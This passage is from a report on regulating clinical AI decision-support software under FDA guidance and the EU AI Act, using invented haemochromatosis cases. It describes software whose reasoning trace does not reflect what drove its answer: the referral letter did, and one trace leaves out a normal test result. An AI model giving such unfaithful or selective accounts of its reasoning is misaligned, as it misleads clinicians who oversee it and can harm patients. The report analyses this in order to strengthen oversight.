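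The FDA's recommendations on disclosure concern the product more than its reasoning about a patient. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, developers should state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says they should also provide relevant information about the individual patient, including what is known and unknown. Covington says the guidance does not address AI, which leaves open whether a model's written trace counts as part of the basis for its recommendation.

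The rule assumes that professionals who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so, and will then avoid relying primarily on the recommendation. But the legal test is whether the developer intends the software to make this review possible, so a product can pass without evidence that anyone does the review. Specialists in the PreA study spent 15 seconds on each report. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, physicians who read a chain of thought accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the answer.

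The rule may also encourage developers to add persuasive traces. A trace that seems to explain a recommendation could help a developer argue that a product needs no FDA clearance, even if the trace does not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias.

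The Act thus accounts for the risk that clinicians will defer to the machine even when they can see an explanation. But awareness of this risk is a modest safeguard. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite their training.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14.

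| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products in the second row. Prof. Valmed, certified in the fairly high-risk class IIb, probably belongs there. Until August 2028, the EU's medical device rules will continue to govern such software, but the AI Act's specific duty on automation bias will not apply to it.

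### A sound trace that did not drive the answer

In another invented case, a 54-year-old man has had months of tiredness and aching knuckles. His family doctor's referral letter ends with "haemochromatosis?", a disease in which the body stores too much iron. A specialist's software also suggests haemochromatosis. Its trace cites two abnormal blood results and recommends a genetic test. The results are a raised ferritin (a sign of high iron stores) and a high transferrin saturation (the share of the blood's iron-carrying capacity in use). Both results are real, and the reasoning follows standard guidelines. The specialist looks up both results, checks a guideline and orders the test.

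Later, the hospital runs the case again without the question in the referral letter, and the software no longer suggests haemochromatosis. When the hospital reverses the blood results in the trace, the suggestion does not change. The trace played no part in producing the suggestion, a possibility that the editing experiments by Xu and colleagues made hard to dismiss. This leaves open whether the specialist had reviewed the "basis" of the recommendation.

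There is a good argument that the specialist had reviewed the basis for the software's recommendation. In medicine, the basis for a diagnosis normally means the findings and knowledge that justify it. The FDA recommends disclosures of this kind, none of which requires an account of the model's internal computation. The specialist checked the patient's results against a guideline and would have ordered the same test if a colleague had suggested it. The rule is meant to prevent clinicians from relying primarily on the software, and the specialist did not rely on it in that way.

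The opposing argument is that the law refers to the basis for the software's recommendation, which was the letter, while the specialist reviewed a justification that played no part in the recommendation. Such a justification can mislead the specialist even when every sentence in it is true, because they may count the software as a second opinion when it has only repeated the letter's opinion.

Suppose the specialist gives haemochromatosis a 50% chance before looking at the blood results. If an independent adviser then names the disease, and is four times as likely to do so when it is present as when it is absent, the specialist's estimate should rise to 80%. If software names the disease by repeating the letter, it adds no new evidence, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

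A second patient shows why the method of review matters. His letter contains the same question and his ferritin is also raised, but his transferrin saturation is normal, which suggests another cause, such as inflammation or fatty liver. The software again suggests haemochromatosis, and its trace mentions only the ferritin. A specialist who checks each statement in the trace will find nothing false, but one who starts from the guideline will look for the saturation, see that it is normal and doubt the diagnosis.

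Checking the software's recommendation against the record and guidelines therefore protects the patient whether or not the trace is faithful, and it seems a fair reading of what the American rule requires. Checking only the trace is a much weaker safeguard, because the software selected which findings to include. The fuller check takes longer and may use up most of the time the software was supposed to save. It also works less well when no guideline covers the patient's problem, as with many rare diseases.

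Even a careful specialist would not discover that the software repeats referral letters. A developer could discover this by rerunning past cases without the letters, and could report the result in the description of validation that the FDA recommends. Specialists would then know to disregard the software's agreement with a referral letter, even when the reasoning trace is convincing.
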